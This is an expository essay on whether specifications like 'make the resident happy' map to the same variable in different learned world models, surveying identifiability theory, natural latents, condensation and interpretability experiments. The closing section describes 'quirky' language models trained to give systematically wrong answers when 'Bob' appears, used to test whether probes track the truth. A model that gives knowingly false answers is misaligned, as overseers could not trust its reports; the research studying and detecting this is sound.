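A designer who has found the right variable in one learned model would like the same specification to work in the next one. That depends on how fully the data determine a model's variables. Statisticians call a class of models identifiable if no two different models in it assign the same probabilities to all observable data. Kori and Russo call this "strong identifiability" and consider it too strict a requirement for a world model. For example, two models of a robot's table might store the red block and the blue block in opposite slots and still produce the same predictions and decisions. A more useful standard is identifiability up to an equivalence, under which models that fit the same data may differ only in ways that preserve the relevant meaning.

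Which changes are harmless depends on what the model is for. If an agent maximises a utility function over its model, Kori and Russo require the utility function to change along with the states. If T converts states of one model into states of another, the second utility function must give T(s) the same value that the first gives s. If the actions and their effects also correspond, so do the best policies in the two models. But a specification in words can match something different in the new model, and Hibbard's world with one hidden variable is small enough to check how this happens.

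### One world, two sets of variables

In that world the agent's observations show s and v but not r, and it earns utility for guessing "the variable that neither o nor p shows". Now describe the same world with a variable w in place of r, where w is true when r and v differ (w = r xor v). No information is lost, because r = w xor v. Hibbard's rules become:

- s = previous w, with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01
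- w = (previous s) xor (previous w) xor (previous v)
- v = (previous w) xor (previous v)

| Step in the cycle | s | v | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both models give every possible sequence of observations the same probability, so no amount of data can favour either. But in the new model the unobserved variable is w, so the same specification gives the agent a different goal. The agent can achieve this goal perfectly, since w is always the xor of the last two values of o. It also has the same reason as before to stay out of the delusion box. If the designer wanted the agent to guess r, its guesses would be right at only three of the seven steps. Over the long run, including the spells when all three variables are false, they would be right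 half the time, no better than chance.

More generally, the third variable could be the xor of r with any function of s and v. There are 16 such functions, so there are 16 models that predict equally well, and the specification picks out a different variable in each.

Hibbard's agent would still choose r, because it gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. His rules use one xor and the rewritten ones use three. If each variable name or operation takes three bits, the rewritten rules are 12 bits longer and 4,096 times less probable at the start. The data never change this ratio. However, Hibbard writes out the noisy rule for s twice, once for the usual value and once for its opposite. If both are counted, his model has two xors, the difference shrinks to six bits, and the ratio falls to 64. The margin therefore depends on the programming language, and a language with the rewritten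 rules built in would make those rules more probable.

People may also prefer simple descriptions, so the designer and the agent could plausibly settle on the same one when there are only three variables. The argument is weaker for a concept like "happy", because people did not arrive at it by looking for the shortest program that predicts a care home, and nobody trains neural networks by comparing program lengths.

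### Recovering latent variables up to a rotation

Researchers usually obtain identifiability by assuming more about the world and the training method. These assumptions might involve a known pattern of change over time, experiments that alter one variable, or labels. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept Modulation Models* that most existing guarantees apply only to a particular kind of model.

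*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a guarantee for LeJEPA, a version of the JEPA design that LeCun proposed for world models. The paper considers a world with N latent variables, z, which an unknown, possibly very complicated process turns into images. An encoder turns each image into a representation made of N numbers. Training pulls together the representations of each pair of related images, such as nearby frames of a video. It also forces the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve of the same width in every direction, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same representation.

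The theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time and that each is Gaussian. From one image of a pair to the other, they change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old value and the new one. Write h(z) for the representation that results from z. Under these assumptions the average squared distance between paired representations is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and training reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder has then undone the unknown process completely, except for the choice of axes.

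The proof splits each learned number into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Across a pair, a linear function of z has correlation ρ, a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a purely cubic one has ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. A learned number that is half linear and half quadratic, by variance, has correlation 0.855. Training brings the two members of each pair as close together as possible, so it removes every part except the linear one.

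This guarantee helps a designer who uses a linear probe. Suppose a resident's state consists of two independent variables, mood and politeness. The encoder might learn (mood + politeness)/√2 and (mood − politeness)/√2. Neither number is mood, but adding them and dividing by √2 gives mood exactly, so a linear probe can find it. Without the guarantee, a model might contain all the information in a form that no linear probe can read. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, built such a case by passing the state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible but nonlinear function. Nonlinear probes recovered the state perfectly, but linear probes did poorly.

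The guarantee applies equally to mood and every other direction. Suppose a resident's tendency to smile is 0.8 · mood + 0.6 · politeness. This is also a standard Gaussian variable that changes at the same rate, and a linear probe can read it just as well. The designer therefore still needs labels to choose between mood and smiling. Choosing a direction is a much smaller task than choosing among all possible rules for sorting cases. If the relationship is linear, N accurate numerical labels from sufficiently varied cases will determine the direction.

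Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning with the learned variables gives the same plans as planning with the true ones, as long as rotating the state does not change the costs. Rotation does change a cost that depends only on mood, so the theorem does not cover "make the resident happy" until someone finds the mood direction and rotates the cost to match.

How much of this applies to real systems depends on the theorem's assumptions. Within this class of worlds, Klindt and colleagues prove that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which training is guaranteed to recover the variables linearly. They argue that important variables are often sums of many small influences and therefore roughly Gaussian, but describe such points as "arguments rather than evidence". Independence is also a strong assumption. A resident's mood, health and friendships affect one another, so they could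 not all be separate latent variables in the theorem.

A further theorem limits the error when training falls short of its optimum. If δ is the excess in the training loss, ε is the deviation of the representation's covariance from its target, and D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), then the squared error summed over all the latent variables is at most D + (ε + D)². With δ = 0.018, ε = 0 and ρ = 0.9, D is 0.1 and the limit is 0.11. If ρ is 0.99, the same excess gives a limit of about 1.7, which is not very informative when each latent variable has a variance of only 1. The limit is therefore weak for variables that hardly change from one image to the next, although in the simulations recovery was best when ρ was high.

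In artificial worlds built to satisfy the assumptions, linear recovery was almost perfect with up to 2,048 latent variables. With images of a simulated two-joint robot arm, the learned representation explained about 95% of the variance in the true joint angles when these were sampled from a Gaussian, but the overall fit never rose above 50% when the arm was pursuing a goal. Such an arm spends its time in a few useful positions, so its data are neither Gaussian nor evenly spread. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend exploration that resembles a random walk, which is another reason to separate learning from acting, as Hibbard does.

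The experiments also varied the size of the representation. With eight true latent variables and a smaller encoder, training kept some combinations of the variables intact and dropped the rest. Nobody yet knows what determines which combinations training keeps, and mood might be among those it drops.

### Natural latents

The LeJEPA theorem concerns one training method, but John Wentworth, who formulated the pointers problem, has looked for conditions under which a variable must be available in any good model, however the agent learned it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses its own latent variables to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever ones he uses.

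She can be sure if Λ is a natural latent, meaning that it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in the other.

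The guarantee holds because Bob's latent variable has to explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Λ, since X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so Bob's variable must determine Λ as well. Only a redundant variable, meaning one that X₁ and X₂ each determine, can come with this guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂, and Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂.

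Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem includes error terms. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: the result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and anything already known has an entropy of zero. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂, whichever is larger, and let ε_med measure how far Bob's variable falls short of perfect mediation. Then

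uncertainty about Λ given Bob's variable ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red.

For example, a coin with an unknown bias is flipped 1,000 times, and the flips are split into two halves of 500. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation is exact. An estimate of the bias from either half has a standard error of at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. The two estimates will usually be close but not identical, so redundancy is only approximate.

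To calculate the error in bits, Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser variable, whether heads or tails came up more often. They take two batches of 1,000 flips from a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After seeing one batch, an agent has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. If Bob's latent variable is the bias, it therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's majority.

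The uncertainty comes almost entirely from nearly fair coins. With biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, the batches disagree for fewer than one coin in fifty. If every coin in the box had a bias between 0.47 and 0.53, they would disagree for more than a quarter of the coins. "This coin favours heads" therefore works as a shared concept for the first collection but works poorly for the second, so whether a concept is natural depends partly on which cases the world contains.

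### Whether happiness is a natural latent

The care-home resident is happy with probability 0.6, and she smiles with probability 0.8 if she is happy and 0.2 if she is not. X₁ and X₂ are two glimpses of her face on the same day. Her happiness has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which one glimpse reduces only to 0.70 bits. Even if the mediation error is zero, the theorem's upper limit on the remaining uncertainty is 1.4 bits, which guarantees nothing because it is higher than the original 0.97 bits.

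More evidence can change this. Suppose X₁ is 25 glimpses in the morning, X₂ is 25 in the afternoon, and her mood lasts all day. If the glimpses are independent given her mood, each set leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about it. Then any agent that predicts her smiles as well as Alice does, and fully explains how the morning's smiles relate to the afternoon's, must have a variable or combination of variables that almost determines her happiness.

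But the glimpses are probably not independent given her mood, since a polite resident smiles morning and afternoon even on a bad day. The two sets of glimpses show how often she smiles, just as two batches of flips show a coin's bias. The natural latent is then her tendency to smile, and the theorem guarantees that this variable will translate between models. Her happiness translates only to the extent that her smiling indicates it.

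Using different kinds of evidence helps with politeness. Alice could let X₁ be the resident's face and X₂ the resident's sleep, appetite and what she tells her sister. Politeness affects the resident's face but should have little effect on her sleep. However, both also depend on things such as pain and medication, so happiness alone no longer mediates between them. Alice could add those causes to her variable, but it would then represent a broader notion of well-being, and the resident's face or appetite alone might not be enough to determine it.

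Happiness therefore does not clearly meet the conditions, and whether it does depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. Hibbard's world shows the same dependence. The value of r at any step equals the value of o one step earlier and the value of p one step later, so r is an exact natural latent over those two observations. But w is almost exactly a natural latent over another pair, because the two previous values of o determine it and the next value of o reveals it to within 0.08 bits. Any model that predicts these observations contains the information for both variables, and the conditions give the designer no reason to prefer r.

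The theorem also leaves open what form the translation takes. If Bob keeps the whole of X₁, for instance every pixel of the morning's video, Alice's variable is a function of his because it can be computed from the video, but that is of little use to a designer. If Bob's variable is itself a natural latent over the same observables, each variable is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to settle on natural latents, because a system with limited capacity has reason to pass on as little information as it can. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem, and acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

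### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable for a group of observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with many variables at once, some of which affect everything and some only a few things. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts it with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts information so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of it.

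As *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains, each latent variable in the theory contributes to a particular set of observables. The variables that contribute to an observable must together determine it exactly. A model's score on a group of observables is the sum of the entropies of all the variables that contribute to anything in the group, counting for each only the information not already in the variables above it. A variable is above another if it contributes to all the same observables and more. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the group. A model is a perfect condensation if it reaches this minimum for every group.

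Suppose a nurse files two reports on a resident. The morning report gives the resident's mood and whether she ate breakfast, and the evening report gives the same mood and whether she ate supper. Suppose also that the three facts are independent and that each carries one bit of information, like a fair coin toss.

| Latent variables | Morning report (minimum 2 bits) | Evening report (minimum 2 bits) | Both (minimum 3 bits) |
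|---|---|---|---|
| Mood contributes to both reports, and each meal to its own | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One variable holds all three facts and contributes to both reports | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "Mood xor breakfast" and breakfast contribute to both reports, supper only to the evening one | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last model replaces mood with a mixture of mood and breakfast, much as w replaced r. It predicts the reports just as well, but recovering the mood for the evening report also requires breakfast, which takes an extra bit. Condensation therefore rules this model out without reference to program length.

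Eisenstat proves that in any two perfect condensations of the same observables, a variable together with all the variables above it in one condensation, and the corresponding combination in the other, determine each other. In the example, mood has nothing above it, so every perfect condensation contains mood, at most with its two values relabelled. Breakfast has mood above it, so the theorem guarantees agreement only on the pair. A model that keeps mood as the shared variable but stores "breakfast xor mood" in place of breakfast also reaches every minimum. So even between perfect condensations, a specification that refers to a lower-level variable could match the wrong one.

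A perfect condensation requires every observable to determine all the variables that contribute to it, which is the redundancy condition again. A single glimpse of the resident's face does not determine her mood, so it can't be an observable in a perfect condensation. Eisenstat's approximate version of the theorem covers imperfect models, where neighbouring variables can hold some of the information about a concept. Recovering one agent's concept may then require a slightly larger set of the other agent's variables.

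Any natural latent yields a condensation, with up to twice the error. The agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of the agreement theorem for condensation.

It is less clear that trained models condense. *A summary of Condensation* compares several models of 36 points that fall into four clusters, with the clusters arranged in two groups. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' shape scores well, close to the minimum, for most sets of points. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets. A generative model that draws one random vector and passes it through a neural network also scores badly on most, because even a question about a single point requires the whole vector. All three can describe the same data, so good prediction alone does not ensure that an agent's variables score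 well, as the agreement theorem requires.

### What competent behaviour reveals

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked in 2024 what an agent's behaviour implies about its model, whereas the results so far compare models directly. Levine explains their theorem with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable, either 0 or 1, determines how well each treatment works. Experimenters set the variable to 1 with probability α, tell the agent what they have done, and watch how its choice changes as they vary α.

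For example, suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients when the variable is 1 and 20% when it is 0, while treatment B cures 50% either way. If α is the probability that the variable is 1, A's overall cure rate is 0.2 + 0.7α, so the best policy is to switch from B to A when α exceeds about 0.43. An observer who sees the agent switch there can write an equation that the agent's implied estimates of the cure rates must satisfy. Other interventions produce other equations, and together the equations determine the probabilities and the causal structure.

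Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all problems that meet their regularity conditions, a nearly optimal agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The agent must fall short of the best policy by at most δ under a whole family of interventions, which change variables or hide some of its observations. When δ is small, the model's error grows roughly in proportion to δ, and when δ is zero, the model is exact. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's action does not alter the variables its utility depends on. Kori and Russo cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to cases where the action does alter them.

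Richens and Everitt then proved a similar result with David Abel for agents that pursue multi-step goals. An observer can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. For goals made up of n sub-goals, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail.

These theorems support the existence condition, since an agent that copes with enough different situations must in some sense know how the relevant parts of the world work. But as Levine points out, they do not show how, or even whether, the agent represents that knowledge internally. The observer chooses the interventions and describes them in the observer's own variables, and the extracted model uses those variables too. In a version of Hibbard's world where experimenters can flip r or v, an agent with the w model can respond to a flip of r by flipping w in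 its model, and to a flip of v by flipping both v and w. It then makes exactly the same choices as an agent with the r model, so the observer recovers r from either agent.

The theorems therefore can't show a designer where to attach a utility function inside the agent. They also don't help the designer discover an unknown goal, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a model and a goal.

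Interventions, however, can provide evidence that passive observation can't. Flipping v changes one variable in the r model and two in the w model, so a learner that prefers models in which each outside interference changes only one variable would have a reason to choose r. This reason doesn't depend on a programming language. In Hibbard's original world, the agent's actions don't affect r, s or v, so it never gets this evidence. An agent acting in a care home gets a little, because it can give a resident a painkiller and see what else changes, but it can't change her happiness while holding everything else fixed.

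### The case for shared variables

Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a hopeful view that goes further than any of these theorems. It proposes that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from that part, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts. If so, a capable AI would already have most of the variables people care about. According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, researchers hope to identify the part of an AI that works like a utility function and connect it to the AI's representation of what its users value.

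Word learning is everyday evidence for this. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. This evidence may not extend to AIs, because babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them and an AI does not. The reply is that separately trained neural networks also develop similar representations. Whether they do is an experimental question, and similarity between networks would still not show that the theorems' conditions hold.

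The theorems require the agents to make the same predictions about the chosen observables, and their error terms do not cover disagreement about those predictions. Current world models often predict poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three, including a version of Dreamer, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They compared the latent states each model predicted with those it inferred from what actually happened. None of the models faithfully reproduced its environment's dynamics, though two could earn high rewards. When the models learned from images, their predictions for the cart and pole drifted visibly within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. High reward is therefore poor evidence that an AI's model makes the same predictions as anyone else's.

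A defender can answer that prediction will improve, and that the two models only have to match on the observables in question. Alice and Bob may disagree about the weather and still share a concept of temperature. This reply is fair for coins and gases. But when the variable is happiness, the designer wants an AI because it will predict some things about the residents better than people do. The two models therefore disagree about those things by design, and the theorem applies only where their predictions still agree.

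The conditions also have to hold closely. An error of 0.058 bits is small for a coin, but the single smile had an error of 0.70 bits, which made the guarantee vacuous. More observations reduce the error only if each new one is wrong for a different reason. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the limit describes the worst case. A translation may exist even where the theorem doesn't guarantee one, just as two people usually understand each other about happiness without satisfying any exact condition. But the designer then relies on experience with particular models instead of a guarantee.

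Finally, people's values would have to depend on variables of this kind, and some seem not to. Redundancy requires a fact to leave traces in several places, but people also care about facts that leave almost none, such as the misery of a resident who never shows it. Her misery may still affect her sleep, her hormones and what she remembers next week, and representing it would help an AI that predicts all of these. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case in which part of a system's state persists while everything else gets scrambled. The persistent part is then approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. A depression that lasts for months might qualify, but a disappointment that the resident hides at lunch and has forgotten by supper would not, even though the people who wrote "humans are happy" may well have meant to include it.

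## What experiments find inside trained models

The theorems about shared variables hold only under conditions that trained networks may not meet, so researchers also test what training produces. They usually choose settings where they know the true state of the world, such as simulated planets, board games or arithmetic. They check whether a network trained for another purpose, such as predicting what comes next, represents that state.

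### Predicting orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

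Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using the rule that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², and the same force explains much besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

They reasoned that a learner's assumptions about the world show in how it extrapolates from a few examples, so they tested the network's extrapolation instead of looking for the force in its activations. They built 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of the true Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They then trained a separate copy of the network further on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs on other orbits. If the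 network had relied on the Newtonian state, orbits in similar states would have received similar outputs. Instead, the copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

They then trained it on the force. Given the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also had it predict the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems. To find the law of gravity that these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), so it didn't depend on the distance to the sun. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample when the learner received the true state.

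Part of this failure was predictable. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its orbit contains hardly any evidence about its mass, and therefore about the strength of the force. But two of the tests avoid this problem. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had a length of 1. This cancels the masses and leaves a quantity that depends only on the planet's position relative to the sun, which the network receives as input. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses. The law it implied, m₁/eʳ, correctly increases with one mass and decreases with distance, but it is not Newton's law.

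The network did not need a variable for force to predict positions, and a care-home model may not need one for mood to predict smiles and button presses. However, the test is indirect. It shows that the network did not readily use the Newtonian state for new tasks, but its activations could still contain information about that state.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. The networks received only lists of moves. After training, the top prediction from each of the five types of network was a legal move about 90% of the time.

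This time the researchers gave each board a random yes-or-no label and trained the networks further on a few examples. They then tested whether each network gave the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and whether, over many random labellings, it usually gave different answers for lists that lead to different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the first, the transformer scored 0.70, and an identical transformer never trained on Othello games scored 0.71. The other four types of network improved on this measure with Othello training. On the second, all five types scored lower after learning Othello than before.

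The scores were probably lower because the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards had the same set of legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares but still got the legal moves exactly right, so it had kept the distinctions it needed for its next prediction. A model trained to predict what residents do next might likewise represent a contented resident and a resigned one the same way if both are about to go to lunch.

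Earlier research that probed the activations directly had more encouraging results, though they depended on how the experimenters described the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes read the board much better when they classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, than as "black" or "white". A disc's colour is the xor of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. The variables r and w in Hibbard's world are related in the same way. A designer who had used a linear probe to look for black discs might have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

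The test used by Vafa and colleagues avoids this mistake because it checks only whether two boards are the same, regardless of how they are described. But it doesn't show where in the network a designer should attach a utility function, and it can test only for a state that somebody has already thought of.

### Chess concepts that were new to grandmasters

A network may also contain useful variables that nobody has thought of. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

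AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that the search preferred and several that it rejected. They assumed that it preferred the first because that line contained more of some concept, or less of it. In the first case, they looked for a direction v in the network's activations z such that

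v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected) at every step of the continuation.

Many directions satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which tends to set most entries to zero. They checked the method by applying a simpler version to concepts people had already labelled. The resulting directions correctly ranked 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, and 76% for the more complicated features used by the chess program Stockfish.

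The researchers kept a candidate concept only if AlphaZero could teach it to an earlier version of itself from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduce the concept's direction better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

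| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then withdraws the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

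All four players improved, but each was tested on only a few puzzles. The first three had 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth had 16, so the fourth player's gain amounts to one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

Still, the result somewhat supports the idea that people could study a model's unfamiliar variables and then decide what to do with them. It does not show how many of those variables people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected the ones that were easiest to teach. Chess is also a favourable case, because people can test a new chess concept by checking whether it helps win games, and they have no such test for a new concept of happiness.

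### A direction for wellbeing

The designer of the care-home agent has the opposite problem, which is to find out whether the model has a particular human concept. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked for the concept of wellbeing in models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They used about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. People had judged which scenario in each pair was more pleasant. For example, eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a capsule of laundry detergent.

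Researchers took OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which represents each text with 1,536 numbers, and found the direction along which its embeddings of the scenarios varied most. They used the human judgements only to decide which end of this direction meant "more pleasant" and where to set the threshold. This method picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, had scored 74.6% after training on the full set of judgements.

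The people who wrote the scenarios had been asked to make them differ in pleasantness, so it is not surprising that pleasantness was among the things that varied most. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such a dataset is itself a form of supervision. A designer would want a variable for wellbeing to stand out almost without labels, as it did here, but in an ordinary collection of texts the leading direction might reflect subject matter or style instead.

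The single direction also gets about one pair in four wrong. With 300 directions and more use of the labels, the best accuracy was 81.8%, and Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 result of 88% from prompting GPT-4. Within each model family, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones with 300 directions, but sometimes did worse with only one. A larger model may therefore contain more information about wellbeing without that information being easier to find.

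The labels are a more serious limitation. The writers judged each scenario from the point of view of a typical person in the United States, so a direction that fits their answers could represent wellbeing or what an American observer would call pleasant. The scenarios also state what happened, so the pairs do not test whether the direction would detect the misery of a resident who smiles for the staff. The choice of people seems to matter too, since *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that language models predict wellbeing better in some places than in others. That finding is about the models' predictions, not their internal variables, but a probe built on the same knowledge could have the same gaps.

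### What a model can put into words

Selecting a variable would be much easier if a designer could type "happy" and get back the corresponding direction in the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that does roughly this for Anthropic's Claude models. The method measures how a small change in an activation h at one layer changes the activations at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. Applying the model's own output layer to J·h then gives each word in its vocabulary a score that estimates how strongly h disposes the model to output that word at some point.

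The method can reveal steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and the word "spider" scores highly in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

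These word directions make up only a small part of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it mentioned a given concept, and split them into a word part, made from at most 16 word directions, and a remainder. The word part typically contained 6 to 7% of the variance. In one test, the model selected an item, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the word part with that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

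A probe trained on labels could therefore read a concept accurately from the remainder, which holds most of the variance but has little influence on the model's output. This may not matter for an agent that computes its utility from the probe, but it does matter if the designer uses the model's own answers to check the probe's readings, because the answers and the readings may come from different representations.

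Changing a variable inside a model can change its answers about that variable without changing its behavior in other tasks that involve the same information. In one experiment, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model read a passage in Spanish. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

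In a related experiment with 11 passages, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed length. It broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, yet number words were essentially absent from the scores. They appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was. A designer who searched for the line-length variable only while the model was continuing the text would have missed it.

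The method is promising for selection because it starts from a word. But it finds what the model is disposed to output, and a model may be disposed to output "happy" for reasons unrelated to how anyone feels. For example, a care-home model writing a reassuring letter to a resident's family could use the word whatever the resident's mood. The basic version also covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which excludes "cheerful in company but lonely". Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete.

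### Testing for the fact with Alice and Bob

A probe might track the fact or, like ARC's human simulator, what somebody would report. To find out, experimenters need a model in which the two differ and they know which is which. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by training eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the arithmetic set, for example, the models learned to label a sum as correct for "Bob" if its first digit was one too high.

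The researchers trained their probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the labels don't determine which one a probe learns to detect. They then applied the probes to Bob prompts, where the two answers differ.

The measure of success was the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random true example than to a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best type of probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's mistaken answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on Alice prompts with correct labels. The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between the other two scores. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

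This is encouraging, because ordinary training could have produced a probe that followed the model's answer instead of the truth, but usually did not. Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well as at the best layer. A designer can find this layer using only trusted examples.

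In the reverse test, probes trained on Bob's answers to Bob prompts also did not switch to Alice's answers when applied to Alice prompts. The models apparently represented both answers whichever name appeared, and the training labels determined which answer a probe read. If the labels contain an observer's mistakes, the probe may learn to read those mistakes just as reliably.

A method called contrast-consistent search needs no human labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and looks for a direction that gives them probabilities adding up to 1. Probes trained this way rarely followed the model's false answers, but they were less accurate and recovered only 54% of the gap in the hardest test. On one model, the share they recovered fell from 67% to about zero when the phrasing of the questions varied, while the best labelled method fell only from 87% to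 83%.

Another approach only flags unusual prompts, without trying to find the truth. Mallen and colleagues recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that produced an unusual pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, without having been given any Bob examples. They did worse on three sets of questions in which the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that they were detecting more than the unfamiliar name. An agent could use such a detector to avoid plans whose outcomes its probe may be misreading.

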